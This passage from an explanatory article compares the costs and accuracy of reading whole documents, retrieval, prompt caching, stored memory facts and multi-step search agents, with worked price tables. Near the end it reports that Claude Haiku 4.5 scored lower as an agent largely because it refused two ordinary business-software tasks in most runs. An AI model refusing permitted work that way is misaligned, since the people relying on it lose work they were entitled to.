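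Pre-Route's small router costs about $0.00016 per decision, compared with $0.00076 for Self-Route's first step, but that first step usually produces the answer too, while Pre-Route still has to retrieve and answer. Using the shares in the table for Qwen3-235B, the total cost of a question about a 100,000-token document would be about $0.010 with Self-Route, $0.007 with Pre-Route and $0.028 if the model read the whole text every time.

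Choosing a method from a title and a few opening lines is hard. Qwen3-235B chose correctly about 53% of the time without guidelines and 70% with them. The researchers argue that models have a latent ability to choose the right method, because without guidelines at least one of eight attempts was right 87% of the time. But with only two options, eight coin flips would include at least one right choice more than 99% of the time.

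### Reading retrieved pages window by window

Self-Route and Pre-Route need a document that fits in the context window. In open-domain question answering the collection is too large for that, but a system can still decide how far down the search results to read. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025), BM25 ranked whole Wikipedia pages and Gemini 1.5 Pro read the highest-ranked batch. The model either answered and named the page it had used, or replied that the answer was not there and got the next batch. Batches of 60 pages worked best on Natural Questions.

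The scores are exact match, with the average number of pages read in brackets.

| Pages in the prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 50.2 |
| Top 100 | 57.2 | 83.9 | 51.8 |
| Top 200 | 56.9 | 83.1 | 51.1 |
| Batch by batch | 57.8 (77) | 83.9 (65) | 52.0 (70) |

The paper reports a saving of more than 50% in tokens. That fits a comparison with the 200-page prompt, since the method read 62% to 67% fewer pages. The 100-page prompt scored better than the 200-page one, and compared with it, the method read 23% to 35% fewer pages and scored at most 0.6 points higher. The method therefore saves a moderate amount of reading at about the same accuracy.

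It works because the right page is usually in the first batch. When the team started with the lowest-ranked pages instead, the model had to reject an average of 3.8 batches before reaching a relevant page, and accuracy fell considerably. Given only batches without a relevant page, Gemini gave a false answer 54.3% of the time instead of saying that the answer was missing. If that rate held for every batch, the model would correctly reject one irrelevant batch 46% of the time and four in a row only 4% of the time. Adding up to eight solved examples to the prompt, half of them showing a refusal, did not help.

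Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones may refuse more reliably. Self-Route also relies on the model's ability to refuse, but the model judges only one set of chunks per question.

### Prompt caching

Routing saves tokens when each question comes with a different document. If many questions concern the same document, the developer can also reuse the model's processing of it. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for a document at the start of a prompt are the same whatever question follows. With prompt caching, a provider can store these vectors and load them for the next prompt that begins with exactly the same text.

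Caching helps little with retrieved chunks, because the set usually changes with each question. For caching to work, the question also has to come after the document, since a change near the start of a prompt invalidates the cache for everything after it.

Providers charge extra to store a prompt and much less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, $10 to write a prompt to the cache for five minutes, $16 to keep it for an hour, and $0.20 to reuse it. A cached token costs a fortieth of the normal price on this model, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a tenth on most older Claude models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price for GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google also charges for storage time, at $0.50 per million tokens per hour for one of its Gemini models until the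 end of 2026.

### The cost of several questions about one document

Suppose a user asks $q$ questions about a document of $D$ tokens while it stays in the cache. If $p$ is the normal price of an input token, $w$ the multiplier for writing to the cache and $c$ the multiplier for reading from it, the input costs

$$C_{\text{whole}}(q) = pD\,[\,w + c(q-1)\,]$$

Google's storage fee would add a term proportional to $D$ and the number of hours. With retrieval, the cost is

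$$C_{\text{chunks}}(q) = I + pRq$$

where $I$ is the cost of building the index. $I$ is very small, about $0.002 for 100,000 tokens at the price of a common embedding model. The answer costs the same either way if it has the same length, so both formulas leave it out.

The table gives the input cost in dollars for a document of 100,000 tokens, excluding the cost of the index. The two amounts of retrieved text are 1,500 tokens, from the Self-Route example, and 16,000 tokens, about where GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off in Databricks' tests.

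| Model | Questions | Whole text, cached | 1,500 retrieved tokens | 16,000 retrieved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.128 |
| | 10 | 1.18 | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| | 100 | 2.98 | 1.20 | 12.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1.25 | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 2.15 | 0.15 | 1.60 |
| | 100 | 11.15 | 1.50 | 16.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| | 10 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
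| | 100 | 1.24 | 0.30 | 3.20 |

Retrieving 1,500 tokens is always cheapest. But with 16,000 retrieved tokens, the whole text becomes cheaper from the 10th question on Fable 5.2, the 11th on GPT-6.1 Sol and the 20th on GPT-6 Astra. After the first question, each later question costs $pcD$ with the whole text and $pR$ with retrieved chunks, so the whole text eventually becomes cheaper whenever $R$ is greater than $cD$. On Fable 5.2, $cD$ is 2,500 tokens for this 100,000-token document. If good answers require retrieving more than that, sending the whole text with every question will eventually cost less.

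Caching also reduces Self-Route's potential savings. Once the document is in Fable 5.2's cache, reading all of it costs $0.02 per question. Self-Route would cost $0.012 for the chunks plus 23% of $0.02, or about $0.017, and might give a worse answer.

These results depend on the questions arriving close together. Someone who asks one question a day about a contract pays the full $0.80 each time on Fable 5.2, 67 times the cost of 1,500 retrieved tokens. Reading the whole text also costs more as the text gets longer, while the price of the retrieved chunks stays the same. For a document of a million tokens, the first question costs $10 with caching and each later one $0.20. Caching does not help with the 2018 Wikipedia because the text would not fit in the window.

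### Stored facts instead of the full history

Chat assistants have a similar problem with old conversations. In March 2026, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared sending the full history with every question and sending only stored facts. Their memory system used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to extract short facts from the conversation and retrieved the 20 closest ones for each question, about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini then answered. In the other condition, GPT-5-mini read the whole history. These are the total costs per user for histories of about 100,000 tokens:

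| Questions | Stored facts | Full history, cached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

Extracting facts from the history costs more than reading it once, so using the stored facts becomes cheaper only at about the tenth question. The break-even point is 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and nine for one of 500,000.

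Answering from stored facts was much less accurate than using the full history on two of the three benchmarks. On LongMemEval, whose histories the table uses, the memory system answered 49.0% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5-mini with the full history answered 82.4%. A saving of two and a half cents over 20 questions is hard to justify when accuracy falls by 33 points. The gap was larger on LoCoMo, at 57.7% against 92.9%, and smaller on PersonaMem v2, which tests stable personal details, at 62.5% against 69.8%.

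Many of the errors came from the extraction. One user mentioned going to yoga twice a week and later three times a week, but the store kept only the earlier fact, so the system answered "twice". Retrieving passages of the original conversation would have kept the later remark available, but the study did not test this.

The break-even point also depends on the price of cached text, which Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit set at a tenth of the normal price, as OpenAI charged for GPT-5 models. With the same formula, the break-even point would rise from about 10 questions to about 20 if cached text were a twentieth of the normal price, and to about 50 if it were a fortieth. They also left out the surcharge that providers now add for writing to the cache. Including it would lower the break-even point.

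### Searching in steps

Self-Route's only fallback is to read the whole text. A model can instead search repeatedly. It writes a query, reads the results, decides what is still missing and writes another query, until it has enough to answer. In the *Family Guy* example, the second query can name Lacey Chabert because the first search returned her name.

Searching in steps addresses the failures on multi-step questions that the DeepMind team found with single searches. On the *SagaScale* novels that fit in the context window, it closed more than half of the gap between a single search and reading the whole text. It helps little with counting and other questions whose evidence is spread through the whole collection.

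A long context window is useful here as working space. Each step adds a query, some results and perhaps some reasoning to the prompt, and the model needs the earlier steps to decide what to do next. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens and the model processes the whole prompt again every time, the total input is

$$s + 2s + \dots + ns = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

With 20 steps of 5,000 tokens, the final prompt has 100,000 tokens, but the input across all steps totals 1,050,000 tokens, which would cost $8.40 on Claude Fable 5.2 without caching. Caching reduces the cost because each prompt begins with the previous one. Writing 100,000 tokens to the cache costs $1.00, and reading 950,000 from it costs $0.19.

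Searching in steps also adds charges for the searches and the model's output. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so 20 searches cost $0.20. Output costs $40 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, so a searching model that writes 4,000 tokens per question, as the models in Belcak's tests did on LOONG, spends $0.16 on output alone. For the same price, it could read 20,000 new tokens or 800,000 cached ones. Searching a single document in steps can therefore cost more than reading all of it if the developer has already cached it. Searching in steps is most clearly useful for collections too large for the context window.

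### Training a model to search

Early systems prompted models to search in steps. Others fine-tuned the model on examples of good searches, which are hard to produce in large numbers, as *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts each question, searching freely, and gets a reward based on its final answer. Training then makes the text of successful attempts, including their search queries, more likely.

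*ReSearch* (2025) used a version of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. If the model makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and the six wrong ones less likely, because they scored 0.25 below. Nobody has to write out the correct series of searches, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search.

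*Search-R1* (2025) trained models in a similar way. The model writes a query between two special markers, the system runs the search, and the model continues its reasoning with the results. Two models trained this way beat baselines with retrieval by a relative average of 41% and 20%; a 41% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 42. The baselines had the same retriever, training data and starting models, so the gain probably comes from how the models learned to search. Such training does not make up for a weak model on hard questions. The two search-trained models in the LongR comparison scored close to guessing.

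### Current models with search

The leading models of 2026 routinely search in steps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 82.1% on WANDR, a test of searching in steps, compared with 72.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.7% for Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%.

These scores show that models are getting better at research with tools, but they don't show how much the searching contributes, because the table has no scores for the models without it. The developers of the leading models do not seem to have published that comparison for ordinary open-domain questions in 2026. Search probably helps less with well-known facts than it did for the models of 2023, because newer models have learned more of them in training. It should still help a good deal with obscure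 facts and with events after a model's training.

Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026) compared one search with several in *TILES*, though with slightly older models and on business software tasks. They gave five models 42 tasks and a company's internal knowledge base. In one condition, the prompt contained the 25 passages that best matched the task in a single search of the whole knowledge base. In another, an agent searched one part of it and worked out the answer in several steps. The single search raised average accuracy by 28.9 points over no retrieval, and the agent raised it by 26.6.

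The difference comes mainly from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 81.9% with the single search and 70.7% with the agent. Its agent score was lower largely because it refused two tasks in most of its agent runs. The other four models averaged 88.5% with both methods. Each entry in the knowledge base states one piece of knowledge, so a single search could often find what the task needed, and the extra steps added little.

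The agent could also search only one part of the knowledge base, which it did not always choose well. On three tasks, all the models scored far lower with the agent than with the single search. Sriram and colleagues traced this to searches in the wrong place or among distracting documents, corrected the setup and ran those tasks again. On one of them, accuracy was about 6% even after they pointed the agent to the right group of documents, because a broad finance document kept ranking above the specific notes the agent needed. Moving the notes to their own topic raised accuracy to about 72%. The agent's average includes these corrected runs, so without the corrections it would have trailed the single search by more.
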